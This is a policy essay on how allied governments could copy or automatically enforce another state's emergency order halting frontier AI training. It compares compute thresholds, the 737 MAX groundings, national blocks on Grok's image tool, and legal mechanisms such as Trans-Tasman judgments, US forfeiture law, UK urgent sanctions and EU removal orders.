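Governments choose some delays and can drop them in an emergency. The first Dutch order on chipmaking equipment, Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), gave two months' notice. Its explanatory note says that the minister had taken account of the minimum period between publication and entry into force. A year later, another minister extended the controls to more machines under the same decree. That order, Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2024), appeared on 6 September and took effect the next day. The ministry had involved the industry beforehand and thought a quick start would harm it less. The extension was smaller than the original order, but it shows that the two months' notice was not a fixed legal requirement.

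Testing can also go faster if officials already know the model. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes a US agency that could review an acute threat within 72 hours, impose a temporary order and issue a written determination within 30 days. Rasser thinks 72 hours would be enough because the agency would be checking a specific claim against results from earlier tests. An ally that had never had access to the model would probably need longer, unless it relied on the American findings.

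Some laws give companies a set period to comment but allow exceptions. Article 94 of the EU's AI Act, for example, normally guarantees a provider ten working days, but the European Commission need not give them in an urgent case. Skipping this step carries a legal risk, as the British Treasury found when it lost in court to Bank Mellat, which it had not heard first. A government could reduce that risk by issuing a short temporary order and hearing the company while the order is in force.

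Gaps in the law, like those in Japan's and the EU's AI acts, are harder to fix because ministers cannot waive the need for a legal power, and the only remedy may be a new law. Parliaments can pass one quickly when they agree that there is an emergency, as Britain's did with the Coronavirus Act 2020, which became law six days after its introduction. They may take much longer if the evidence of danger is a foreign government's secret assessment of a model that has not hurt anyone.

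C could pass the necessary law before any emergency, perhaps with a deadline for ministers to decide on an ally's request. In the 60-day example, this could cut C's delay to ten days, the same as B's, and exposure would fall from 14.6 to 9.6 full-capacity days. An instant order in B would save only two days. With C's law in place, D would account for 6 of the remaining 9.6 days, and faster action in B or C could not reduce those 6.

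## How mirror orders come to differ

Even if B's government agrees with everything in A's stop order, its mirror order will probably differ. The order can forbid only what B's law lets the government forbid, and B's own officials and judges will interpret it. The differences matter most when a company has machines in several states. If the company can move each task to a state whose order permits that task, the halt in practice covers only what every order forbids.

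### What two orders can disagree about

Suppose A forbids both training and running a model, while B relies on a law like Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, which is aimed at models on the market. The developer in B has to withdraw its product but can keep training the next version and let its own engineers use it. When the halt ends, that developer may be well ahead of a competitor in A that stopped everything. Two orders can also use the same word for different work. "Training" might mean only pretraining, the long first run, or it might include the reinforcement learning that follows, which rewards the model for good answers.

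The orders may bind different people. If A's order binds developers and B's binds one cloud company, a developer in B can rent machines from another cloud company. If B's order binds only the developer, it does not cover anyone else who has a copy of the weights.

Each government will also want exemptions, probably for its own armed forces and intelligence agencies. The American order of June 2026 exempted American citizens. An exemption for safety testing is sensible because officials need to know whether a fix works. But testing a model means running it, and a developer could describe a lot of ordinary work as testing.

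Mirror orders can also start and end on different dates. If A's order starts on day one and lasts 90 days, it ends on day 91. A 30-day order that B issues on day ten ends on day 40. Unless B renews it, companies in B can resume work 51 days before companies in A.

A court may end one state's order early while the other state's order stays in force. Britain's claims over *Spycatcher* had different results in different countries, and a company that challenges a halt needs to win in only one state to restart work there. The governments may also disagree about when it is safe to lift the halt. A might be satisfied once the developer adds a new safeguard, while B insists on testing it first.

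### Two thresholds for the same halt

A government that wants to stop only the most capable models has to define them, and often does so by setting a threshold for the number of computing operations used in training. The July version of the American FRONTIER Act sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure.

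The EU's presumption appears to be unchanged. According to the law firm Steptoe, the amendments that took effect in July 2026 include later deadlines for high-risk AI systems, which are a separate category. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update the figure, and that the Commission had not committed to doing so.

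Suppose A halts all training above 10^25 operations and B's mirror order uses 10^26. Four invented projects in B show the difference.

| Project in B | Operations | Under A's threshold | Under B's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large developer's biggest model | 3 × 10^26 | Stops | Stops |
| An efficient developer's best model | 6 × 10^25 | Stops | Continues |
| A smaller company's model | 2 × 10^25 | Stops | Continues |
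| A university's model | 8 × 10^24 | Continues | Continues |

The second project is the worrying one, and it is realistic. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. An order with B's threshold would therefore miss most of a leading developer's models from that year, though it might still catch the largest. In a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov points out that Kaplan's statement is consistent with Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 having used more.

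In the 60-day example, B has 20% of the computing power and acts on day ten. If half of the restricted work in B falls between the two thresholds, that half continues for the remaining 50 days and raises total exposure from 14.6 to 19.6 full-capacity days. Total exposure would have been the same if B had waited until day 35 and copied A's threshold exactly. A government may therefore gain nothing by rushing out a weaker order.

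The orders need the same compute threshold and the same rule for counting operations toward it. A model might take 7 × 10^25 operations to pretrain and another 5 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning. The total of 1.2 × 10^26 is above B's threshold, but neither stage is above it alone. According to backslashN, Anthropic's figures include the later stages.

Timing causes a similar problem. If a developer spreads those 1.2 × 10^26 operations evenly over 60 days, the run passes 10^25 on day five and 10^26 on day 50. An order that applies only once a run has passed 10^26 would not take effect until five sixths of the work was done. A drafter can avoid this by covering any run that the developer expects to pass the threshold.

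The lower threshold also has drawbacks. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to exceed it within months, so a halt at 10^25 would stop many projects that nobody considers dangerous and give many more companies a reason to sue. The EU also meant its figure to create a presumption of systemic risk, not to trigger a halt. Tech Jacks Solutions explains that a company can rebut this presumption by showing that its model poses no such risk. If B's order copied that feature, a developer could win an exemption from a halt that bound its competitors in A.

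Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for regulating large developers. It had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, a Californian AI law. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, and that relying on 10^26 alone had left the Hugging Face breach outside regulation. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes it trains more efficiently. He wants regulators to consider a model's abilities as well as its computation.

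Any fixed computation threshold will become outdated as training becomes more efficient. If a developer learns to produce the same model with a quarter of the computation, the largest project in the table will need only 7.5 × 10^25 operations, and B's order will no longer cover it. Allies could instead name the models they fear or define them by test results, but using test results would require them to agree on the tests.

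### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have dealt with a similar problem. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Another 737 MAX had crashed in Indonesia less than five months earlier, killing 189. No authority could ground the aircraft everywhere, so each regulator decided for itself.

The grounding orders were spread over seven days. China grounded the aircraft first, on 11 March, and Indonesia followed nine hours later. The same day the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft, told other regulators that it was still safe to fly. Australia, Singapore, India and many others grounded it anyway on 12 March. FlightGlobal notes that several European countries acted before the EU's aviation safety agency did. Canada and then the United States followed on 13 March, Japan and Russia on 14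 March, and Algeria and Uruguay on 18 March.

Allowing the aircraft to fly again took much longer, and the regulators were much further apart.

| Regulator | Grounded (2019) | Cleared to fly | Days after US clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 13 March | 18 November 2020 | 0 |
| Canada | 13 March | 18 January 2021 | 61 |
| European Union | 12 March | 27 January 2021 | 70 |
| Australia | 12 March | 26 February 2021 | 100 |
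| India | 12 March | 26 August 2021 | 281 |
| Malaysia | 12 March | 2 September 2021 | 288 |
| China | 11 March | 2 December 2021 | 379 |
| Indonesia | 11 March | 28 December 2021 | 405 |

Chinese airlines waited even after China cleared the aircraft. China Southern did not fly one with passengers until January 2023, more than two years after the United States cleared the aircraft.

The regulators had set different conditions from the start. According to Good Morning America, China required measures that would "effectively ensure flight safety", while Indonesia wanted to inspect its aircraft. Travelweek's *Boeing and the worldwide grounding of the 737 Max* reports that regulators in China, the EU and Canada also planned their own reviews of Boeing's new software. When the EU and Canada cleared the aircraft, each added its own requirements. Canada, for example, let pilots switch off a warning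 device whose false alarms had distracted crews.

The groundings also differed in scope. China's order covered Chinese airlines, whereas the EU also barred foreign airlines from flying the aircraft into, within or out of its territory. The FAA let aircraft already in the air continue to their destinations, but two Turkish Airlines flights bound for Britain had to turn around. In June 2019 the airline Norwegian tried to move an empty 737 MAX from Málaga to Stockholm. Germany refused to let it through, and it landed in France.

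The seven days are encouraging for an AI halt, and the 405 are worrying. But the regulators could cite two crashes, and airlines could still fly other types of aircraft. A government that halts AI work may have no disaster to justify the halt and no substitute to offer.

### What the aviation treaty supplied

The regulators could move quickly partly because the Chicago Convention of 1944 and its annexes had already settled many practical questions. "737 MAX" meant the same design everywhere. Each aircraft is registered in one country, which certifies that it is fit to fly, so every regulator knew which aircraft it was responsible for. The country where an aircraft is designed has to pass safety information on to the countries that register it. The FAA did this through its standard notices, first defending the 737 MAX, then announcing that it had grounded the aircraft, and finally announcing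 the aircraft's return.

The rules on accident investigations also give certain countries a right to take part. Ethiopia led the investigation because the aircraft was Ethiopian and had crashed there, and the United States joined as the country of manufacture. French investigators read the flight recorders, so a regulator that distrusted the FAA did not have to rely on American evidence alone.

No treaty gives governments anything similar for AI. A has no general duty to warn B about a dangerous model, and B has no right to join A's investigation. An aircraft is easy to find and cannot be copied over the internet, whereas no international register shows B which data centres on its territory hold a copy of a model. A developer can also change or rename a model in an afternoon, so the two governments may not agree that they are looking at the same one.

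Even with the convention, each regulator decided for itself whether to ground the 737 MAX and when to let it fly again, so the groundings were not uniform. A similar treaty for AI could help governments act sooner and on the same facts, but their orders might still end a year apart.

### The Grok image tool

Governments have already responded separately to one AI product, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In May 2025, cases began to surface of people on the social network X asking Grok to alter photographs of women to show them in bikinis or transparent clothing. By late December such requests had become a trend. The women had not consented, and some of the people pictured were minors. The table shows some of the measures that followed.

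| Country | Measure | Law or stated ground | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Blocked Grok on 10 January | Human rights, dignity and online safety | Restored access on 1 February |
| Malaysia | Blocked Grok on 11 January | Sexual images made without consent | Restored access on 23 January |
| Philippines | Blocked Grok on 16 January | Laws on child pornography (2009) and cybercrime (2012) | Lifted the block on 21 January |
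| Japan | Asked X for improvements on 9 January | AI Promotion Act, which has no penalties | X had not replied a week later |
| United Kingdom | Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January | Online Safety Act 2023 | The data-protection regulator opened its own on 3 February |
| France | Ministers reported Grok to prosecutors on 2 January | Criminal law, with a separate request to check compliance with EU platform rules | Investigators searched X's Paris offices on 3 February, and the case was still open in April |
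| Canada | A minister ruled out banning X on 10 January | Privacy law, in a separate investigation | The privacy commissioner found a breach in June |

Ireland's data-protection regulator and California's attorney general also opened investigations. All these authorities were looking at much the same conduct, but each used the laws available to it. The three blocks started within a week of one another and lasted 22, 12 and 5 days. Malaysia restored access after X announced more safeguards, and the Philippines restored it after xAI promised to remove certain tools.

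None of the blocks stopped the tool in other countries. xAI changed it while governments were complaining. On 9 January it stopped Grok's account on X from making images for people who did not pay, and on 14 January it announced that X users could no longer use Grok to undress real people. Verified users could still do so, as could anyone using the separate app or website, and people were still making such images in June. Pressure from several governments may have contributed to the changes, but their separate demands did not bring about a halt.

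Patchy measures did some good here, because a block in Malaysia could make it harder for people there to misuse the tool. A local block does much less against a model that is dangerous wherever it runs.

### How separate decisions catch mistakes

The 737 MAX is also the best argument for letting governments differ. *Boeing 737 Max Is Grounded Across the World* (Palazzo and Whitley, 2019) reported that American regulators repeated their support for the aircraft even after the EU had banned it. If other countries had been bound to follow the FAA, their airlines would have kept flying it. By the time the FAA grounded the aircraft, 51 other regulators had already done so. The FAA cited new evidence of similarities between the two crashes, but it was also under pressure to explain why it disagreed with nearly everyone else.

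China was right about the Boeing 737 MAX 8, whatever its motives for grounding it. According to FlightGlobal, people could still dismiss the order as political when only China and a few smaller airlines had acted, and South China Morning Post's *China taking lead to ground Boeing 737 MAX 8* describes it as a challenge to American authority. An ally that ignored every warning from a government it distrusted would miss some real dangers.

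The FAA's mistake was to act too late, but a second government can also refuse to copy a halt that should never have started. In June 2026 Anthropic's tests showed that less capable models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. An ally that had seen those results might reasonably have declined to mirror the American order. Separate decisions can also limit abuse. If A orders a halt mainly to hold back a foreign competitor, B's ministers can ask for evidence of danger and refuse to act without it, much as the EU's courts refused to uphold sanctions on Yassin Kadi.

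The same independence also makes a justified halt less likely to cover every ally. Suppose each government judges a danger correctly nine times out of ten, and their mistakes are unrelated. If A orders a halt by mistake, B will copy it only one time in ten. But if the danger is real and A has acted, the chance that both B and C follow is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. In about one such case in five, at least one of them would let the work continue.

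In practice, A's and B's mistakes would often be related. If B sees only A's summary of A's own tests, it will probably repeat any error in them, so its decision adds delay and little protection. A second decision is most useful when B can run its own tests on the model or hear from the developer. This is another reason to give allies access to models before an emergency.

Which mistake is worse depends on the danger. An unnecessary halt of a few weeks costs companies money and deprives customers of a service, which could be serious for a hospital that relies on the model. If an ally wrongly lets the work continue, a developer may finish a dangerous model and copy it to places where no government can recover it. For a threat that severe, B has good reason to impose a short halt on A's word and then investigate for itself. Most of the aviation regulators similarly grounded the 737 MAX within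 days, before anyone had fully explained the crashes, and made their own detailed reviews before letting it fly again.

One weakness of temporary halts is that a government can keep renewing them. B could reduce this risk by requiring its officials to publish their own findings before each renewal. If they kept the halt in place long after A had lifted its own, the halt would mainly hurt B's companies and customers, who could challenge it in B's courts.

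## Laws that give a foreign order effect without a fresh decision

Mirror orders are slow and uneven because each government decides for itself whether to stop the work, and how. A parliament can avoid this by deciding in advance that certain foreign orders will take effect in its country. A statute can override the rule against enforcing foreign public law, and Lloyd-Jones accepts that treaties can too, such as those under which states help collect one another's taxes.

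Several laws already give foreign orders effect without a fresh decision, in matters such as fraud, confiscated money and terrorist videos. They differ in who decides whether the foreign order takes effect, what evidence they see, on what grounds they can refuse, and how long the process takes.

### Judgments that cross the Tasman Sea

Australia and New Zealand signed an agreement on court proceedings and regulatory enforcement in July 2008, and each passed an act to carry it out. Under New Zealand's *Trans-Tasman Proceedings Act 2010*, someone who wins a final civil judgment in an Australian court can usually register it in a New Zealand court, for a fee of NZ$135 according to the New Zealand Ministry of Justice. The court's registrar must register any judgment that qualifies, and it then has the same force as a New Zealand judgment.

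Section 68 of the act expressly overrides the rule against enforcing foreign public law. A New Zealand court may not refuse to enforce a registered judgment on the grounds that doing so would directly or indirectly enforce an Australian public law, or that the judgment imposes a civil penalty. The Federal Register of Legislation (2021), Australia's official collection of statutes, lists a corresponding section in the Australian act.

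The arrangement covers civil penalties unless the government excludes a particular kind, but covers criminal fines only under laws that each government has listed. New Zealand's list, the *Trans-Tasman Proceedings (Regulatory Regime Criminal Fines) Order 2013*, contains Australian laws on companies, banking, cartels and consumer protection. Australia's list is in its *Trans-Tasman Proceedings Regulation 2012*, which by April 2024 also included New Zealand laws on food and medicines. Neither list contains an AI law, but New Zealand's government could add one to its list by order, without a new act.

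Australia and New Zealand have also dropped the common-law requirement that a judgment be for a fixed sum. New Zealand's act covers judgments that order someone to do or stop doing something, and the law firm McCullough Robertson (2020) confirms that Australia also enforces New Zealand judgments of this kind.

If A were Australia and C were New Zealand, A's regulator would therefore have a much better chance than in England. It still could not register its stop order, because the act covers decisions by courts and certain tribunals, and a regulator is neither. It would have to sue the cloud company in Australia and win a final injunction. The company would normally have 30 working days, or about six weeks, just to respond to the claim.

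The act also excludes any order whose breach is a criminal offence in the place where the court made it. Australia could therefore make it a crime to defy the halt or have New Zealand enforce it, but not both. The American FRONTIER Act would make wilful disobedience of its orders a crime, so a treaty with the same exclusion would not cover them.

A faster procedure applies to competition cases about a company misusing its power in a market that spans both countries. In these cases, the New Zealand act also covers interim injunctions, including those an Australian judge grants without first hearing the company. If the two governments extended this procedure to AI halts, an Australian judge could probably stop a New Zealand data centre within days.

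The company would have few defences. A New Zealand court must cancel the registration if the judgment did not qualify or if enforcing it would be contrary to New Zealand's public policy. The only other ground for cancelling it concerns property outside Australia. A company that disputes the danger has to go back to the Australian courts, although a New Zealand judge can pause enforcement while it does so.

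New Zealand can enforce a registered Australian judgment only for as long as Australia could. If an Australian court lifted the halt, the halt would therefore end in both countries at once. Separate mirror orders can end at different times. The Boeing 737 MAX groundings, for example, ended more than a year apart in different countries.

### The American forfeiture statute

The United States has a narrower exception for property that a foreign court has confiscated. The Second Circuit's *Federative Republic of Brazil v. Fu* (2014) explains how it works. The case concerned $6.8 million in a New York bank account, which American agents had seized in 1999 as suspected drug proceeds but failed to prove their case. In 2012 a court in São Paulo convicted a Brazilian, Antonio Pires, of financial fraud, found that the money came from his scheme, and ordered its forfeiture to Brazil. The liquidators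 of a Cayman Islands bank also claimed the money.

A judge in New York awarded the money to Brazil, but the Second Circuit reversed because paying Brazil would have meant enforcing Brazilian criminal law. It told the judge to give Brazil time to use section 2467 of title 28 of the US Code, a law enacted in 2000 that allows such enforcement.

Under the statute, as published by GovInfo (2018), the foreign government first sends the Attorney General its court's judgment, a summary of the facts, and a sworn statement that it gave affected people notice in time to defend themselves. The Attorney General then decides whether helping would be "in the interest of justice", and no court can review that decision. If the Attorney General approves, the US government asks a federal court to enforce the judgment.

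The court must enforce the foreign judgment unless the foreign legal system is incompatible with due process, the foreign court lacked jurisdiction, affected people did not get proper notice, or someone obtained the judgment by fraud. It must accept the facts stated in the judgment. In the Second Circuit's view, these conditions address Learned Hand's worry about judges interfering in foreign policy. Congress and the executive choose which countries and which requests to support, and judges consider only jurisdiction and fair procedure.

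This resembles Chief Justice Street's approach in *Spycatcher*, except that the exception comes from the legislature, as the High Court of Australia preferred.

Final enforcement under section 2467 can take years. In 2015, the Philippines asked for help recovering about $40 million from an account that former president Ferdinand Marcos had opened in New York. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Another Federal Statute Relating to Foreign Judgments* (2025), the Justice Department approved the request in 2016, but the case was on appeal until August 2025. Opponents of the request included 9,539 victims of human rights abuses under Marcos. An American court had awarded them about $2 billion from his estate, but they never collected it.

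Temporary orders are much faster. In the Pires case, a Brazilian court issued a warrant for the money in December 2004, and an American judge froze the account on 26 January 2005. In 2010 another appeals court held that the statute allowed a freeze only after a final foreign judgment. Congress amended the statute that December, and American courts can now freeze property even before the foreign case begins.

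Freezing a developer's chips could help stop its work, but A could not get a freeze under the current statute. Apart from drug crimes and certain other offences, the statute covers a breach of foreign law only if the same conduct in the United States would allow the government to confiscate property. Training a model in defiance of a foreign stop order would not meet that test until Congress created a similar offence.

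### An ally's sanctions as a trigger

In Britain, a minister can use an ally's decision as a reason to make a temporary British one. The *Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018* normally requires the minister to have reasonable grounds to suspect that a person is involved in an activity the sanctions target, but in 2022 Parliament added an urgent procedure that lets the minister act before having those grounds.

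The urgent procedure has two conditions. First, the United States, the European Union, Australia, Canada or another country that ministers have named must already have imposed a measure on the same person, and the minister must consider that measure similar to the British sanctions in type or purpose. Second, the minister must consider it in the public interest to use the procedure.

The sanctions lapse after 56 days unless the minister certifies that the normal test is met or that the two urgent conditions still hold. If the minister certifies only the urgent conditions, the sanctions last another 56 days, after which they can continue only if the minister certifies that the normal test is met. An ally's decision can therefore support British sanctions for up to 112 days. A similar procedure covers groups that the minister describes without naming each member.

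At the start, the minister tells the sanctioned person which foreign measure the decision relied on and why the public interest justified acting urgently. The minister gives full reasons only if the sanctions continue on the normal basis. The person can ask a court to review the decision, but can recover damages only if the minister acted in bad faith.

Britain could copy this design in a law on AI halts. The minister would order a British cloud company to stop based on A's order, then have a fixed time to gather evidence that the model threatened Britain. Using sanctions law itself would be awkward, because ministers would first need regulations aimed at dangerous AI development, and the usual sanctions, such as freezing assets, are not designed to stop a computation.

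### UN lists that apply at once

The same British act removes the minister's decision for some UN sanctions. Where the Security Council requires states to act against people on a list, British regulations must cover those people. The act lets the regulations refer to the UN's list "as varied or supplemented from time to time". Britain's regulations on Islamic State and al-Qaeda do this, so when a UN committee adds a name, an asset freeze applies in Britain without a minister signing anything.

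When the UN adds someone to its sanctions list, no British official weighs the evidence or can refuse to apply the listing. That person can ask the British government to seek their removal, but a British court cannot take them off the UN's list. The EU's freeze on Yassin Kadi's assets failed in court because the EU had relied on the UN's list in this way.

An international body with the power to halt AI work could use the same method. Its orders would start and end everywhere on the same day, but states would have to trust it a great deal. If the body were the Security Council, any of its five permanent members could veto a halt, including the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based.

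### One-hour removal orders in the EU

Inside the European Union, an authority in one member state can give some orders directly to a company in another. The best example is *Regulation (EU) 2021/784*, which covers terrorist content online. If a French authority finds such content on a service based in Ireland, it can order the company to remove the content or block access to it throughout the EU within one hour.

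The French authority must send a copy to its Irish counterpart, which can review the order within 72 hours. The company or the person who posted the content can also request a review within 48 hours, and the Irish authority then has 72 hours to decide. It can reject the order only if the order seriously or manifestly breaches the regulation or fundamental rights. A rejected order loses its effect, and the company must restore the content.

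This reverses the usual sequence, since the company obeys first and the local authority checks afterwards. It works for online content partly because the company has to keep what it removes and can put it back. Similarly, developers can usually pause a training run and resume it three days later, because they regularly save copies of the model. They would lose some time and money, and a service with live customers would lose more, but a short halt would rarely destroy anything.

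Reviewing a stop order would be harder. An official can watch a video and decide within 72 hours whether it is terrorist propaganda. Testing an unfamiliar model could easily take longer, and the host state's officials may never have had access to it. They could still check whether A had followed the agreed procedure, named the right company and supplied some evidence of danger.

The EU can also rely on common rules and a common court, which most allies lack. Its members have agreed on one definition of terrorist content, their authorities must respect the same charter of rights, and the Court of Justice can settle disputes about what both mean. A similar arrangement between Britain and the United States, for example, would need a treaty that defined a dangerous model and provided a way to settle disputes.

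### The AI Act's three-month wait

The EU's AI Act has its own, much slower procedure for extending one member state's measure to the others. Under the act as adopted in 2024, a national authority that finds a risky AI system in breach of the rules orders the company to correct the problem or withdraw the system by a deadline of no more than 15 working days. If the company doesn't comply, the authority restricts or bans the system in its own country and notifies the European Commission and the other member states.

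They then have three months to object. If nobody does, the measure counts as justified under the act, and every member state must take appropriate measures without undue delay. If someone objects, the Commission decides within six months of the notification. If the system breaks one of the act's outright bans, the periods are 30 days for objections and 60 days for the Commission's decision.

Silence therefore counts as agreement, so a hesitant government cannot block a measure by doing nothing. But three months is longer than the whole halt in the 60-day example. A must also usually show that the system breaks the act, and the July 2026 amendments postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems, so for now there are fewer possible breaches. A separate procedure covers high-risk systems that follow the rules but are still dangerous. Under it, the Commission decides whether the national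 measure was justified.

Like Article 93, these procedures would do little about a model still in training. They show that the EU can oblige its members to follow one another's measures against AI products, but the process is slow.

### Which design could carry a stop order

| Law | Who decides | What they see | When they can refuse | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trans-Tasman acts | A registrar, then a judge if the company objects | The foreign judgment | It does not qualify or offends public policy | Days, once there is a judgment |
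| US section 2467 | The Attorney General, then a judge | The foreign judgment and a summary of the facts | The Attorney General for almost any reason; the judge for unfair procedure, lack of jurisdiction or fraud | Weeks for a freeze, years for forfeiture |
| UK urgent sanctions | A minister | The ally's measure | The measure is too different, or acting is not in the public interest | Potentially the same day |
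| UN lists in UK law | Nobody in Britain | Nothing | Never | Immediate |
| EU removal orders | The foreign authority, subject to local review | The order and the content | Serious or manifest breach of the regulation or of rights | One hour, with review in 72 |
| EU AI Act | National authorities and the Commission | The first state's findings | The measure is unjustified | Three months, or 30 days for banned uses |

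The British sanctions procedure looks like the best starting point. It is fast, works without a treaty, leaves the decision with a minister who answers to the local parliament, and eventually requires the government to find its own evidence. The Trans-Tasman system gives the foreign decision more force, but it requires a court case first and developed between two countries with unusually similar laws.

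Suppose B and C both had such a procedure and used it one day after A's order took effect. Each would then have a delay of two days, and exposure in the 60-day example would fall from 14.6 full-capacity days to 7.2, of which D would account for 6.0. The 7.2 total is also lower than the 9.6 that would remain if C only passed an ordinary stop law in advance and took ten days to use it.

This speed would come with weaker protection for companies. A cloud company could be shut for 112 days, the limit in the sanctions procedure, before its own government had to show that the model was dangerous. The law would also have to excuse ministers from hearing the company first, or their orders could fail as the one against Bank Mellat did. Parliament could reduce the harm by setting a shorter period, perhaps two weeks, and by compensating a company if the government failed to find evidence in time. Sanctions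 law offers no such compensation, but a cloud company that has only rented out its computers has a stronger claim to it than most people under sanctions.

Automatic effect would have a bigger drawback, because no second government would review the order before it applied. In the earlier example, where each government is right nine times out of ten, the chance that both B and C join a justified halt would rise from 81% to 100%, but the chance that B copies a mistaken one would rise from 10% to 100%. That trade-off would be hard to defend unless the model could cause a catastrophe within days.

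The American order of June 2026 shows why an ally would want to keep the right to refuse. It cut off foreigners, so a British law giving every American AI order automatic effect could have required British officials to help stop British hospitals from using Fable 5. Under a procedure like the one for urgent sanctions, the minister could have decided that giving the order effect was not in the public interest.

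The ally also has to choose whether to write its own order or refer to A's. If C's order covered whatever A's order covered "from time to time", as the UN rules do, the two halts would have the same threshold and exemptions. But A could then widen the halt in C without asking anyone there. As a compromise, C could copy A's order as it stood on a given date and require the minister to approve any later change.

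### Recognising evaluations first

Rasser, who in July 2026 proposed a 72-hour emergency review, also wants allies to recognise one another's work on AI. He would begin with security evaluations, so that an ally could rely on American results without repeating the tests. Common testing standards would come next, and matching export controls would be a long-term goal. He does not propose that any country carry out another's stop orders.

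He would start there because most of the frontier models that allies use are American, and most allied testing bodies lack the access, computing power and cleared staff to examine them properly. Another reason is that mutual recognition would spare companies a separate review in each country. He suggests building on an existing network of ten governments that work on AI measurement and evaluation, and adding India, Israel, the Netherlands and Taiwan.

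Accepting foreign test results would save less time than a law giving effect to foreign orders. In the 60-day example, B's officials spend five of their ten days testing the model. If they accepted A's results instead, B's delay would fall to five days and total exposure would fall from 14.6 to 13.6. C would gain nothing until it had a law that allowed it to act.

B would also lose the chance to catch A's errors by running its own tests. Rasser proposes having outside evaluators validate the American agency's findings and requiring the agency to publish unclassified ones, which should help. But the agency does not exist yet, and the American centre he would build on has about 30 staff and has received roughly $30 million since 2024, about a tenth of what its British counterpart spends. An ally with a better-funded institute may reasonably prefer its own results.

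Recognised evaluations could still make an urgent procedure safer. C's law might let the minister act at once on an ally's order only if the order came with test results from a body C already trusted. The letter that shut down Fable 5 would not have met that condition because, according to Anthropic, it gave no specific details of the national security concern.
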